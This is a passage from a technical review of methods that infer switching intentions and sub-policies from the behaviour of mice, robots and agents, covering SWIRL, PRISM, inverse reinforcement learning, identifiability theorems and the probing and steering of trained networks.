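A fourth intention also improved the fit, mainly by splitting "explore" into two intentions with similar rewards, but Ke and colleagues kept three for simplicity. An observer who chose the number of intentions by likelihood would report extra switches between the two kinds of exploring.

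The comparison with a single reward has another weakness. Suppose a mouse has one steady goal but rarely turns back on itself, so its next move depends on where it has just come from. A model that uses only the current node can't represent this unless a hidden intention carries the information. It may therefore infer "inward" and "outward" intentions and predict much better than a model with one reward. The single-reward model in SWIRL's comparison used only the current position. Testing a single reward that also depended on the previous position would help to show how much of the improvement comes from switching and how much from memory.

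Measurements other than behaviour can provide stronger evidence. Ke and colleagues also fitted SWIRL to 159 recordings of mice in an empty arena, where the actions were changes between nine common behaviours such as grooming and sniffing. Earlier researchers had measured dopamine in these mice, but SWIRL did not use those measurements. For two of the five intentions, the inferred rewards correlated with average dopamine levels (0.40 and 0.48). This gives some support to those two rewards but doesn't test the switch times, which would require checking whether brain activity changes at the inferred switches.

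### A network that reads the history

A mouse may gradually grow tired or less thirsty, so its chance of switching may depend on more than its current place and intention. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) replaces the table of switching probabilities with a small recurrent neural network. The method, PRISM, processes the record one step at a time and gives a weight fₜ(k) to each intention k. It keeps a separate reward for each intention and uses the same closed-form solver as HIQL.

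The method was tested in a grid where barriers frustrate the agent. A hidden counter records how many barriers the agent has met since its last switch, and the chance of changing intention is 15% times that count, up to 90%. HIQL has to use the same probability whatever the count, while a network can learn to count barriers.

PRISM had the highest held-out log-likelihood on 1,024 trajectories, with HIQL close behind. Sheng and colleagues also measured how much value each learned policy would lose under the true rewards. PRISM's error was 2.40 for the original goal and 5.60 for giving up, compared with 2.51 and 6.12 for HIQL. Sheng and colleagues describe PRISM's errors as the lowest for both, but in their table a model with only one reward has a lower error for the original goal, 2.06.

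The paper plots one trajectory, in which PRISM's belief changes sharply after repeated barriers. It doesn't score the timing of switches across all the trajectories, although the simulation recorded the true intentions. It also doesn't test SWIRL, which can make switching more likely at barriers but can't count them. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement requires a long memory.

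On the 238 mouse trajectories that SWIRL used, PRISM reached a held-out log-likelihood of −0.65 with three intentions, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL. If these are averages per step, PRISM typically gave the mouse's actual move a probability of about 0.52, compared with about 0.48 for SWIRL. PRISM's intentions were again water, home and exploring. The comparison used the version of SWIRL that uses two positions, not the versions that use more positions and had predicted better.

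### Independent intentions

PRISM computes its belief about each step separately:

Pr(zₜ = k | record) = fₜ(k) × πₖ(aₜ | sₜ) / Σⱼ fₜ(j) × πⱼ(aₜ | sₜ)

The formula includes neither the previous intention nor any later move. Given the record that the network takes as input, the intentions at different steps are independent. The E-step therefore takes time proportional to K times the number of steps, compared with K² times the number of steps for HIQL. With three intentions, this saves little time. In the mouse experiment, the whole E-step took 0.03 seconds of each 1.92-second round of EM.

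The shortcut omits smoothing. In the five-move example, the last two left moves made a switch at step 3 much more likely. A forward recurrent network computes its weights for the intentions at step 3 before it receives those moves, and PRISM has no backward pass to correct the weights.

PRISM also has no termination variable, so its output doesn't give the probability of a switch. Suppose it gives two intentions probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at two successive steps. If the steps are independent, the intention differs between them with probability 1 − (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.48. In a corridor where every move is uninformative, an observer using the two-direction rules could be just as unsure of the intention and still put the chance of a switch at only 5%. PRISM's formula doesn't distinguish uncertainty about a lasting intention from frequent switching between intentions.

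An intention lasts in PRISM only if the network's weights stay steady. For the mouse data, Sheng and colleagues encouraged this with two penalties on changes in the weights. One is proportional to the size of the change, and the other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between successive weights. With the published settings, the penalties total 4.4 nats if the weights for two intentions go from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9 in one step, but only 3.1 nats if they pause at 0.5 each on the way. The penalties therefore discourage frequent changes, but they also favour gradual changes over sharp ones, which makes the time of a switch less clear. Sheng and colleagues say that the penalties are not a probability model of how intentions follow one another, and they did not use the penalties in their other experiments.

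### Does the network see the answer?

PRISM's network uses the current state and action to compute the weight of each intention. This is acceptable for labelling a finished record, since the observer has already seen the action. It is a problem if the same weights are then used to measure how well the model predicts that action, because they already depend on it.

Suppose the agent goes left 90% of the time under one intention and right 90% of the time under the other, and nothing in the past favours either intention. A forecast made before the move gives left a probability of 0.5 (a log-likelihood of −0.69). If the agent goes left, a network given the move as input can put all its weight on the left-going intention, so the move scores 0.9 (−0.11 in logarithms). If the agent goes right, the network can put all its weight on the other intention, and the move again scores 0.9. The scores for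 the two possible moves add up to 1.8 rather than 1, so they are not probabilities.

Training can push the network in this direction. Starting from equal weights, the formula gives the left-going intention a probability of 0.9 after a move left. If the network learns to output 0.9 after every such move, the next round multiplies by the action's probability again, and the belief rises to 0.988. Further rounds move it towards 1. The smoothing penalties, when used, counteract this.

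SWIRL doesn't have this problem, because Ke and colleagues compute the held-out likelihood with the forward recursion, which predicts the intention from earlier steps before weighing the new action. Sheng and colleagues give no formula for their held-out likelihood. If they averaged the policies using the network's ordinary output, then −0.65 is not the log-likelihood of a forecast, and one can't compare it directly with SWIRL's −0.73. In the left-right example, seeing the action raises the log-likelihood by 0.59 per step, so using it fully on about one step in seven would be enough to produce the whole gap of 0.08.

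Two of PRISM's own results suggest that access to the action may not fully explain its score. A version with a Transformer network scored only −0.87 on the mouse data, no better than a single intention, so access to the action doesn't guarantee a high score. Sheng and colleagues also tried a variant in which the intention depends on the previous intention and the previous observation. They report, without giving figures, that it reached a comparable log-likelihood in preliminary tests but that its rewards were harder to interpret. Retraining PRISM with only the current state and earlier actions as input, then scoring it on the same held-out trajectories as SWIRL, would give a clear answer.

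### More intentions always help

Sheng and colleagues also applied PRISM to BridgeData V2, a set of recordings of people operating a robot arm by remote control. An image-recognition network summarised each video frame, and clustering reduced the frames to 2,048 states and the arm's movements to 32 actions. With four intentions, PRISM separated moving towards or away from an object, closing the gripper, carrying, and making small adjustments.

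These are the held-out log-likelihoods for different numbers of intentions:

| Intentions | Mouse maze | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.871 | −2.522 |
| 2 | −0.760 | −1.813 |
| 3 | −0.646 | −1.430 |
| 4 | −0.587 | −1.166 |
| 5 | −0.546 | −0.969 |
| 6 | −0.521 | −0.824 |

The likelihood score improves with every added intention on both data sets. Sheng and colleagues say the mouse results level off from four intentions, but the gains shrink rather than stop. They chose four for the robot arm because with five or more the segments became very short and hard to name. Six would have been the better choice if higher likelihood meant more accurate switches.

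We would also expect a steady rise if the network sees the action during scoring. With 32 intentions, each could stand for one of the 32 actions, and the network could pick the matching one at every step. The score would then approach zero, the best possible value, and the "intentions" would just repeat the actions. This is the same collapse into one-step sub-policies, but in this case testing on held-out data wouldn't reveal it.

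The four robot-arm intentions look like phases of handling an object, and their boundaries appear consistent in the recordings the paper shows. But nobody labelled the phases independently, so there is no score for how accurate the boundaries are. The people operating the arm may have had a single goal throughout, such as putting a pot on a stove, and closed the gripper only as a means to it.

### Rewards from a discriminator

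PRISM needs a finite table of states and actions, and Sheng and colleagues point out that clustering loses the fine detail of a robot's movements. Adversarial IRL avoids the table by training a policy against a discriminator, as Option-GAIL does. *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines the policy's reward for each step as log D − log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's probability that the step came from the expert. A step with D = 0.8 gets a reward of log 4 ≈ 1.39, and a step with D = 0.2 gets −1.39. If training reaches its optimum, a function inside the discriminator can serve as the expert's reward.

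*Option-Aware Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Control* (2022) combines this approach with options in a method called H-AIRL. It trains a high-level policy and its sub-policies under one objective based on directed information, which measures how much one sequence reveals about another as both unfold. Earlier methods of this kind trained the two levels in separate stages. A discriminator that takes the current option as input, along with the state and action, can give the same action different rewards under different options. Because its reward depends on which option the learner assigns to each step, a wrong segmentation also distorts the rewards.

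*Option Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning* recovers a reward for each option without a discriminator. Its optimality conditions apply to both the expert's actions and its rule for stopping an option, so where the expert stops is evidence about the option's reward. Intention models that use a single switching table lose this evidence because they don't model switching as a choice the agent makes to serve its rewards.

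## What behaviour alone cannot reveal

The methods described so far return sub-policies and switches for almost any record of behaviour, even one from an agent that has neither. More data doesn't always expose the mistake, because agents with quite different internal rules can have exactly the same probability of producing each possible record.

### Terminations are harder to recover than switches

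Suppose two agents share the same pair of sub-policies. The re-drawing agent, from the two-direction example, stops its current sub-policy with probability 0.1 at each step and then picks either sub-policy with equal probability. The alternating agent stops with probability 0.05 at each step and then always switches to the other sub-policy.

| Agent | Keeps its sub-policy | Changes it |
|---|---|---|
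| Re-drawing | 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95 | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 |
| Alternating | 0.95 | 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 |

The termination indicator affects the record only by changing the sub-policy. If the agents start in the same way, summing over the indicators therefore gives

Pr(states, actions, sub-policies | re-drawing) = Pr(states, actions, sub-policies | alternating)

for every sequence. Summing over the sub-policies as well shows that the two agents produce every record of states and actions with equal probability. An observer using either set of rules gets the same probability of a switch at each step, but not the same probability of a termination. At the last of the five moves in the earlier example, the re-drawing rules put a termination at 0.07 and the alternating rules at 0.01.

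Methods differ on whether the high-level policy can choose the same sub-policy twice in a row. When Villecroze and colleagues generate trajectories, it draws from the full list of sub-policies after each stop, regardless of which one just ended. Jing and colleagues' method requires it to choose a different one.

Choosing the first convention doesn't settle the termination rates when there are only two sub-policies. In each state, the observer can learn two switch probabilities but must infer three numbers from them: two termination probabilities and the chance of picking "right-going". If the high-level policy picks "right-going" three times in four, termination probabilities of 0.2 for the right-going sub-policy and 0.067 for the left-going one give a 5% chance of a switch in each direction. If the observer instead assumes that both sub-policies stop equally often, only a termination probability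 of 0.1 fits those switch probabilities.

With three or more sub-policies, an observer can recover the rates if each sub-policy can stop and be chosen in the state concerned. If the agent leaves A for B twice as often as it leaves A for C, the high-level policy must pick B twice as often as C. Such ratios determine μ, and dividing a switch probability by μ gives β. But this works only if the high-level policy ignores which sub-policy has just ended. It also gives only the rates, not the individual steps at which the agent stopped and re-selected the same sub-policy.

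### Hierarchies that a flat policy can copy

If every sub-policy stops after one step, the sub-policy at one step has no bearing on the next, so the sum over all sequences of sub-policies splits into a separate sum for each step:

Pr(states, actions | s₁) = ∏ₜ [ Σₒ μ(o | sₜ) × π(aₜ | sₜ, o) ] × ∏ₜ P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The bracket depends only on the current state and action, so a flat policy that takes action a with probability Σₒ μ(o | s) × π(a | s, o) produces every record with the same probability as the hierarchical agent. Nor does this average determine the sub-policies. An agent that goes right half the time could be choosing equally often between sub-policies that go right 90% and 10% of the time, or 60% and 40%, or it could have no sub-policies at all.

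A flat policy can also copy an agent whose state determines its sub-policy. Dietterich's taxi follows "get the passenger" while the passenger is waiting and "deliver the passenger" while the passenger is on board. Write g(s) for the sub-policy in force in state s. Then

Pr(states, actions | s₁) = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ, g(sₜ)) × ∏ₜ P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

and the flat policy is simply π(a | s, g(s)). An observer who knows about the two routines can time this switch exactly, by watching the passenger get in. An observer who doesn't know about them has no evidence from the driving that they exist. Certainty about when a switch happened can therefore come entirely from the assumed hierarchy.

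### Renamed and divided sub-policies

Swapping the names of two sub-policies doesn't change the recorded behaviour, and this ambiguity is harmless. Splitting a sub-policy is a more serious problem because it can change how often switches occur without changing the behaviour. Suppose we replace "right-going" with two copies that act and stop in the same way, and the high-level policy picks them with probabilities 0.2 and 0.3, where it used to pick the original with probability 0.5. The behaviour is the same, but a move from one copy to the other now counts as a switch. The chance of a switch from the first copy is the 0.1 chance of stopping times the 0.8 chance of picking a different sub-policy, or 0.08, compared with 0.05 from the original.

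Even the inferred number of switches depends on a convention, such as using the fewest sub-policies that reproduce the behaviour. Under this convention, two sub-policies that choose actions in the same way can still count as separate. For example, if both move right but one usually stops after two steps and the other after twenty, the rightward stretches will have a mixture of lengths that a single constant termination rate can't produce.

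### What unlimited data can settle

For the agent on a line, an observer who knows that the two sub-policies mirror each other can recover the switch rate from how often moves one step apart and two steps apart agree. Successive moves agree 78.8% of the time and disagree 21.2% of the time, a difference of 0.576. For moves two steps apart, the difference is 0.518. In this model, each extra step multiplies the difference by 1 − 2h, where h is the chance of a switch, so the ratio 0.518 / 0.576 = 0.9 gives h = 0.05. Dividing 0.576 by 0.9 gives 0.64, the square of 0.8, which is the gap between a sub-policy's chances of moving in its preferred direction and in the opposite direction (0.9 − 0.1). If the agent chose a sub-policy afresh at every step, both differences would be zero and the observer could recover neither the switch rate nor this gap.

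Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, proved a general result for hidden Markov models. The conditions are that

- a hidden state follows a Markov chain that has settled into its long-run pattern;
- each observation depends only on the hidden state at that moment;
- the observer knows r, the number of hidden states.

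Under these conditions, the frequencies of short runs of observations almost always determine both the switching probabilities and the observation probabilities, apart from the names of the states. With r hidden states and κ possible observations, runs of length 2k + 1 are long enough if the binomial coefficient C(k + κ − 1, κ − 1) is at least r. For example, runs of three are enough for two hidden states and two actions, and runs of five are enough for twenty hidden states and six actions, where an earlier bound required runs of 39.

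"Almost always" means that the exceptions have measure zero, so parameters drawn at random from a continuous distribution would never hit one. But an engineer doesn't draw parameters at random. Allman and colleagues list the conditions from a much older proof by Petrie, which include non-zero observation probabilities and linearly independent rows in the table of switching probabilities. An agent that chooses its sub-policy afresh at every step doesn't meet the condition on rows, because all its rows are the same. An agent with a sub-policy that never takes some action doesn't meet the condition on observation probabilities. Recovery may still be possible in that case, but Petrie's proof doesn't guarantee it.

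A taxi's successive observations depend on one another directly, because its actions depend on its square as well as its routine, and each action changes the next square. It therefore isn't a hidden Markov model of this kind, and Allman and colleagues wrote in 2009 that no identifiability results were known for models with such direct dependence. Including the taxi's square and action in the hidden state would give an ordinary hidden Markov model, but many entries in its switching table would have to be zero or equal to one another. A theorem about almost all tables doesn't cover tables with this structure, since they might all be exceptions.

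Later theorems allow this direct dependence for continuous quantities. *On the Identifiability of Switching Dynamical Systems* (Balsells-Rodas, Wang and Li, 2023) considers a system whose next state has a Gaussian distribution, whose mean and covariance depend on the current state and a hidden regime. The regimes must differ, and the means and covariances must be analytic functions of the state, a strong form of smoothness under which two functions that agree throughout any small region agree everywhere. The data then determine the number of regimes and how each one behaves, whatever rule governs the switching. If the regimes form a stationary Markov chain, the data also determine its switching probabilities.

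*On the Identifiability of Regime-Switching Models with Multi-Lag Dependencies* (Balsells-Rodas, Matsui and colleagues, January 2026) extended the result to systems whose next state depends on several past states. If neural networks represent the regimes, the theorem determines the functions they compute but not their weights.

Neither theorem recovers a switching rule that depends on the state, as β(s, o) does. *End-to-End Identifiable and Consistent Recurrent Switching Dynamical Systems* (Balsells-Rodas, Xiang and colleagues, May 2026) recovers such a rule under further conditions. Somewhere in the state space, every regime must be "sticky", meaning more likely to continue than to change. There must also be a state that the system can reach by several histories, one for each regime, and each history must leave the observer more than 50% sure of its regime. The switching rule must be analytic.

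Strong stickiness can compensate for weak separation, and vice versa. If two regimes start out equally likely, one step is enough when its log-likelihood ratio in favour of the right regime exceeds log((1 + ε) / (1 − ε)), where ε is the largest chance of leaving a regime. For the agent on a line, ε is 0.05, so the threshold is 0.10, and a single move has a log-likelihood ratio of 2.20.

If each sub-policy's actions follow a Gaussian distribution, a mixture of two different sub-policies has a shape that only those two Gaussians, in those proportions, can produce. With two discrete actions, many different mixtures can produce the same frequencies, such as going right half the time. The observer therefore has to get the missing information from several successive actions.

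| Assumption | Agent with discrete states and actions |
|---|---|
| Gaussian next state | Fails. A taxi lands on one of a few squares. A robot with noisy continuous controls may come close. |
| Analytic behaviour within each regime | Fails. Two routines can agree along a whole corridor and differ elsewhere. |
| Analytic switching rule | Fails for an option that stops at a doorway, where β jumps from 0 to 1. |
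| Sticky regimes | Often holds, since sub-policies usually last several steps. |
| Histories that separate the regimes | Holds in some states. Fails if the state fixes the sub-policy. |

The January paper notes that identifiability results exist for certain discrete switching models. For options, Zhang and Paschalidis assume what an identifiability theorem would have to prove. Their convergence theorem requires each round of EM to shrink the estimate's distance from the true rules by a factor κ below 1. But if two sub-policies have separate, unrestricted termination probabilities and a free selection rule, many sets of rules fit equally well, as the switch probabilities above showed. With infinite data, EM started at any of these sets stays there instead of moving toward the true one, so κ can't be below 1. Their numerical test avoids the problem by using a single termination parameter for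 both sub-policies and a single selection parameter for all four states.

### Many rewards for the same behaviour

Even perfect knowledge of how an agent acts, stops and chooses doesn't determine its reward. A standard theorem, known as potential shaping, gives a whole family of alternatives. Let Φ be any bounded function of the state, and let γ be the discount factor, a number below 1 by which the agent multiplies rewards for each step it has to wait. Replace the reward r(s, a, s′) for moving from s to s′ with

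r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Then Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s) for every action, and a Boltzmann-rational agent behaves exactly as before.

To see why, add up the extra discounted reward along any path:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every term except the first cancels, so all the actions available in s₀ lose the same amount of value. The agent's choice depends only on differences in value.

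Sub-policies don't remove the ambiguity between a reward and the same reward shaped by a potential Φ. An option covers several steps of the same path, so shaping lowers the value of every option that could start in state s by Φ(s), and the high-level policy μ stays the same. An agent that can interrupt its options also stops them at the same points, because shaping lowers the value of continuing and the value of choosing again by the same amount.

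Suppose γ is 0.9 and Φ is 10 on the taxi driver's work square and zero elsewhere. The driver now gains 9 for arriving at work, loses 1 for each step spent waiting there and loses 10 for leaving. If the driver leaves one step after arriving, the loss of 10 is discounted to 9, which cancels the gain. An observer could conclude that the driver loves arriving at work, but the same behaviour fits a driver who doesn't care about it. If each intention has its own reward, the observer can choose a different Φ for each.

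Restricting the possible rewards helps. Cundy and Filan's taxi experiments, for example, excluded rewards that paired a bonus for arriving with a penalty for leaving. But their observer still made mistakes if its model left out the driver's routines.

We also can't infer the scale of the reward from behaviour. Doubling every reward and halving λ leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged, so we can't tell whether an agent cares a lot about the reward or chooses carefully.

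### Switches that never happened

An agent with a single rule can appear to switch sub-policies if the observer's description of the state leaves out something the rule depends on. Suppose an agent on a line repeats its last move with probability 0.8 and otherwise turns round. An agent with two sub-policies, "always right" and "always left", that switches between them with probability 0.2 at each step would produce any given sequence of moves with the same probability as the first agent. If the observer added the last move to the state, a single flat policy would fit perfectly and the apparent switches would disappear.

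The missing variable may also be in the environment. If a bridge closes every afternoon, a driver with one sensible rule will take the bridge in the morning and the tunnel later. An observer whose map doesn't include the closure will infer a bridge routine and a tunnel routine, with a clear switch between them. Other drivers changing route at the same time would be a clue to the closure.

Learning can also look like a switch. Suppose an agent's chance of going right rises steadily from 0.2 to 0.8 over 1,000 steps. A model with one switch in the middle, from 0.35 to 0.65, beats a fixed policy by about 46 nats on average, and the penalty for adding the switch is only about 8 nats. The usual comparison would therefore overwhelmingly favour a switch, although the agent made no abrupt change at that point. A model of the steady rise would beat the fixed policy by about 62 nats. Sub-policies in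 a hierarchical agent usually recur, whereas a learner rarely returns to its early behaviour, so two labels that each cover a single unbroken stretch may reflect learning instead of a switch.

### Checks against false switches

An observer can start by testing whether past behaviour helps predict the next action once the state is known. Suppose a driver turns right at a crossroads on 75 of 100 visits after passing the station, and on 30 of 100 visits after coming another way. A flat policy, which depends only on the current state, would have the same underlying rate of right turns in both cases, and the observed rates would typically differ by about 7 percentage points by chance. A gap of 45 points is therefore strong evidence of some kind of memory. Visits within one trip may not be independent, so comparing whole trips is safer.

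A positive result doesn't show that the memory is a sub-policy. The memory could be of a previous move or a fixed destination (as the Wikispeedia players had), or the result could come from a variable missing from the state. A negative result doesn't rule out sub-policies, because an agent would look flat if it re-drew its sub-policy at every step or if its state determined the sub-policy.

The observer can also simulate a flat agent by fitting one policy to the record, use that policy to generate many artificial records of the same length, and run the whole segmentation procedure on each. If the artificial records show as many switches and as large a gain in fit as the real one, the real switches are not evidence of a hierarchy. The simulation is needed because the usual significance thresholds for comparing two models don't apply here. The calculation behind them is invalid because the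 termination rate has no effect on the fit when the two sub-policies are identical.

Jing and colleagues' experiment with a hopping robot was close to such a test, although they didn't intend it as one. The learner converged on three sub-policies even though the demonstrator had been trained without any, so a stable number of sub-policies is poor evidence that the demonstrator is hierarchical.

A flat policy is too weak a baseline if the agent might have memory, so the observer should also compare the switching model with models that have memory but no switches. For the two-direction agent, a model whose next move depends only on its last move can match the 78.8% agreement between successive moves. But it predicts 66.6% agreement between moves two steps apart, and the true figure is 75.9%. A model with more memory could close this gap.

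The May 2026 paper includes a comparison of this kind, on 10,000 simulated videos of a ball bouncing in a box. The regime was the ball's direction, one of four diagonals, and it changed when the ball hit a wall. The switching models were given the number of regimes. Balsells-Rodas and colleagues' own model recovered the regimes with an F1 of 1.000, compared with 0.867 for a version whose switches could not depend on the ball's position. They also tested a recurrent neural network with memory but no switches, and measured how different each model's predicted images looked from the real ones:

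| Model | Image error after 20 steps | Image error after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Switches that depend on the state | 0.003 | 0.027 |
| Memory, no switches | 0.014 | 0.028 |

The two models predicted almost equally well over the longer forecast, even though the regimes were real. Similar predictive performance therefore doesn't show that an agent has no sub-policies. The experiment doesn't test for the opposite error, inferring sub-policies that don't exist, because every video came from a system that switched.

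If the observer can control the situation, the most direct check is to place the agent in the same state after different histories. A flat agent will act with the same probabilities each time. The observer has to keep everything else equal, including the time of day, the agent's stage of learning and any part of the environment that the state leaves out. Otherwise, the check is no better than comparing past visits.

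Interventions can also separate kinds of memory that look identical in a passive record. For example, an experimenter could take the agent that repeats its last move 80% of the time and push it one step to the right while it is travelling left. The agent will probably continue right if it remembers the direction it last moved, but turn back if it is following "always left". An agent that remembers its last decision rather than its last movement will also turn back. That remembered decision lasts from step to step and determines the action, so it is already a sub-policy by the formal definition.

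## Looking for switches inside trained neural networks

Someone watching a mouse in a maze sees only its behaviour. With a trained neural network, an observer can also record the activations (the numbers each layer passes to the next) and change them to see how that affects what the network does. But a trained network's sub-policies aren't labelled, and it may not have any.

Activations are a different kind of evidence from behaviour. Most of the networks in this section compute them deterministically from their inputs, so anyone with the inputs and the network's weights could reproduce them. They therefore contain no information about the past that a full record of the inputs lacks, but they can show how the network uses its past. An observer can look in the activations for a compact summary of the past, such as "heading for red", and test whether the network's next actions depend on it.

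### Clusters and finite-state machines

Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) made an early attempt in *Graying the black box*. They studied deep Q-networks, which learn to play Atari games by estimating the value of each action from the last few screens. They collected 120,000 game states, each with the 512 activations of the network's last hidden layer, and mapped them so that states with similar activations were close together. If the agent entered a cluster in one distinct area and left it in another, they treated the cluster as an option.

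They also automated the search with an algorithm that assigns each state to the cluster that best fits a window of neighbouring states from the same game. A skill is then a transition from one cluster to another. *Visualizing Dynamics* (2016) ranks the possible clusterings by simplicity and by how probable they make the data.

A deep Q-network has no memory beyond the last few screens. If the state includes those screens, the network follows a flat policy, and each change of cluster is a change in the situation. The window is also designed to make clusters last longer. The clusters help explain how the network groups situations, but they don't show that it keeps a routine active over time.

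Recurrent networks do carry a memory from step to step. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, converted such networks into finite-state machines. A machine of this kind has a finite list of memory states, one action for each state, and a table that gives the next state for each observation. The conversion works as follows:

1. Run the trained network and record its memory and its internal summary of each observation.
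2. Train two small networks to compress these into codes made up of −1s, 0s and 1s, and to rebuild the originals from the codes.
3. Insert both into the original network, so that its memory and observations have to pass through the codes. If its score drops, retrain it to match the original action probabilities.
4. List all the codes and transitions that occur, and merge states that behave identically.

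Koul and colleagues tested the method in environments where they knew the correct machine. At each step, the agent had to name which of four hidden modes the environment was in. One environment required only the current observation, another required only counting, and a third required both. The converted networks scored perfectly in every setting but one, where accuracy was 98%. A network that played Pong perfectly needed only three memory states and ten kinds of observation. In other Atari games, some networks made no meaningful use of their memory, and some made no meaningful use of their observations.

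It is hard to learn this much about a network's memory just by watching it play. But the machine's states aren't sub-policies. Each state has a single action, so a change of state may only change the action. The observer still has to decide which groups of states form a sub-policy.

*Unveiling Options with Neural Decomposition* (2024) instead splits a trained policy network into sub-networks and uses some of them as options. The number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so the method keeps a subset that would make it easier to solve tasks the agent has already mastered. This can extract options from an agent that wasn't trained to learn them, but a useful sub-network isn't necessarily a routine the agent switched into and out of.

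### Reading the subgoal with a linear probe

Kobayashi and colleagues, at Google, worked with demonstrators whose subgoals they knew. Their seven-by-seven grid world has eight coloured squares and four walls in random positions, and an agent has to visit some of the colours in a set order. The colours come in fixed pairs, and each subgoal is to visit one pair in order, such as "colour 0, then colour 1" or "colour 2, then colour 3". Each training task combines three subgoals in sequence.

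In the other environment, a simulated four-legged robot called the ant moves on a four-by-four grid with four colours. Here, each colour is a subgoal, and an action sets the torques at the ant's eight joints.

For each environment, Kobayashi and colleagues trained networks on records of expert agents' observations and actions, without rewards or subgoals. The networks learned to predict the next action and, as a secondary task, the next observation.

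Predicting a hierarchical agent well generally requires a belief about its current sub-policy, and a network may represent this belief in its activations.

To check for this in the grid world, Kobayashi and colleagues froze the network and trained a linear probe at each layer, using the true subgoals as labels. Each probe takes the activations at a single step and gives each subgoal a probability. Accuracy was about 30% in the early layers, compared with about 25% for guessing among the four pairs, and rose to about 50% roughly halfway through the network. The probes also gave the true subgoal a higher probability as the network processed more of the agent's moves.

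An accuracy of 50% may be better than it sounds. When an agent sets off, its first moves often fit several colours, so even a perfect observer would sometimes be wrong. A fair comparison would be with the accuracy of an exact filter that knows the experts' rules. The paper doesn't include one, so we can't tell how much of the available evidence the network uses.

The probe also can't show whether the network uses the subgoal, because it could have picked out a pattern in the activations that has no effect on the network's output.

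### A belief about someone else's subgoal

The network learned to predict other agents, so the probe may be detecting its estimate of a demonstrator's subgoal rather than a sub-policy of its own. This ambiguity remains even when the network is choosing its own actions.

Suppose a network has learned to predict the two-direction agent perfectly, and we let it act by drawing each move at random from its own forecast. Its first move is equally likely to be right or left. If the move is right, the network's probability for "right-going" rises to 0.9, just as it would if the agent had made the move. The next move is then right with probability 0.79. Continuing in this way, the network produces every possible record with the same probability as the hierarchical agent.

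But the network never picks a sub-policy. Suppose it produces the moves right, right, left, left, left. Its belief in "right-going" falls from 0.98 after the second move to 0.61 after the third and 0.14 after the fourth, but it never stops one routine and starts another. The first move left is a random draw that causes the belief to change, whereas in the hierarchical agent a switch can cause the moves left.

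A subgoal probe would work on this network too. Its readings would change after each apparent switch in the network's behaviour, even though no switch had occurred.

### Steering with one controller per subgoal

To find out whether the subgoal representation affects behaviour, Kobayashi and colleagues changed the activations. They inserted a linear controller between two layers, which replaces the activations e with

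e + U e

where U is a table of weights. They trained one controller for each subgoal, using the true labels, so that the controlled network would predict the experts' actions during that subgoal. The base network stayed frozen. It has 256 activations at each layer, so a full table has 65,536 entries. In the grid world, they used a restricted form with only 8,192 adjustable numbers.

They then applied the controllers in the right order while the network acted on new tasks. The grid-world task had six subgoals, twice as many as in training, and none of its transitions between subgoals had occurred in training. The network had a high success rate on the new tasks when the controller was near the middle layer, and a lower one when it was at other depths.

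The probe could decode the subgoal from the middle layer onwards, but the controller worked best at the middle layer. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that the later layers turn a subgoal into individual moves. If so, a change near the output would come too late to affect most of that process.

Steering therefore provides evidence that is unavailable from probing. A constant controller produces a long, coordinated series of moves towards one colour, from different starting points and around different walls. The later layers evidently respond to something like a subgoal, and the network can carry out the routine as well as recognise it in others.

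Two results are evidence that training a controller with labels activates a routine the network already had, rather than building a new one. The controllers work in new combinations even though they are small and linear. They also generalised better the longer the base network had trained on prediction, which suggests that they rely on what it had learned.

Even so, the experimenters chose the subgoals and when to switch between them. The result shows that the network can follow a sub-policy imposed on it, but not that it keeps following one without that intervention.

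### The metacontroller

Kobayashi and colleagues then removed the labels. They added a second network, the metacontroller, which has to find both the controllers and the times to change them. At each step, it does the following:

1. An encoder proposes a new code, z̃ₜ, which is a list of eight numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The encoder sets the distribution's mean, μₜ, and variance, Σₜ, using the current activations, a memory of earlier ones, and a summary of the whole record, including the future.
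2. A switching unit produces the switching gate, cₜ, a number between 0 and 1.
3. The gate combines the new code with the old one.
4. A decoder turns the result into a controller, Uₜ, which changes the base network's activations.

The update in step 3 is

zₜ = cₜ × z̃ₜ + (1 − cₜ) × zₜ₋₁

If the gate cₜ (β in the paper) is 0, the agent keeps the old code and its controller, and if it is 1, the new code completely replaces the old one. Values in between blend the two. With a gate of 0.1 at every step, only 35% of the original code would remain after ten steps, so the gate must stay very close to 0 for a sub-policy to last.

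This design's probability model resembles the options model. However, the stopping probability depends on all the activations so far, and each new code is drawn from a fixed normal distribution, regardless of the state or the previous code. Because the codes are continuous, the model never draws the same one twice, so every termination counts as a switch.

In training, however, the gate usually takes the value of the stopping probability instead of a random yes or no. A gate of 0.5 therefore mixes two controllers, which is different from being uncertain about which one is active.

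The metacontroller learns by minimising the sum over all steps of

−log Pr(aₜ | observations and codes up to t) + ρ × KL( N(μₜ, Σₜ) ‖ N(0, I) )

The base network stays frozen. The first term is small when the controlled network predicts the expert's actions well. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the encoder's distribution for the new code and a standard normal distribution. The weight ρ (α in the paper) sets the balance between them.

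### What the bottleneck does

The divergence term acts as an information bottleneck because it penalizes any information the encoder puts into a code, with no penalty for pure noise.

In the grid-world training tasks, the four subgoals are equally common, so a code that identifies one of them carries log 4 = 1.39 nats. For a record with 30 steps and three subgoals, the codes carry 3 × 1.39 = 4.2 nats in total if the encoder identifies each subgoal once and the gate then stays shut, but 42 nats if the encoder identifies the current subgoal again at every step.

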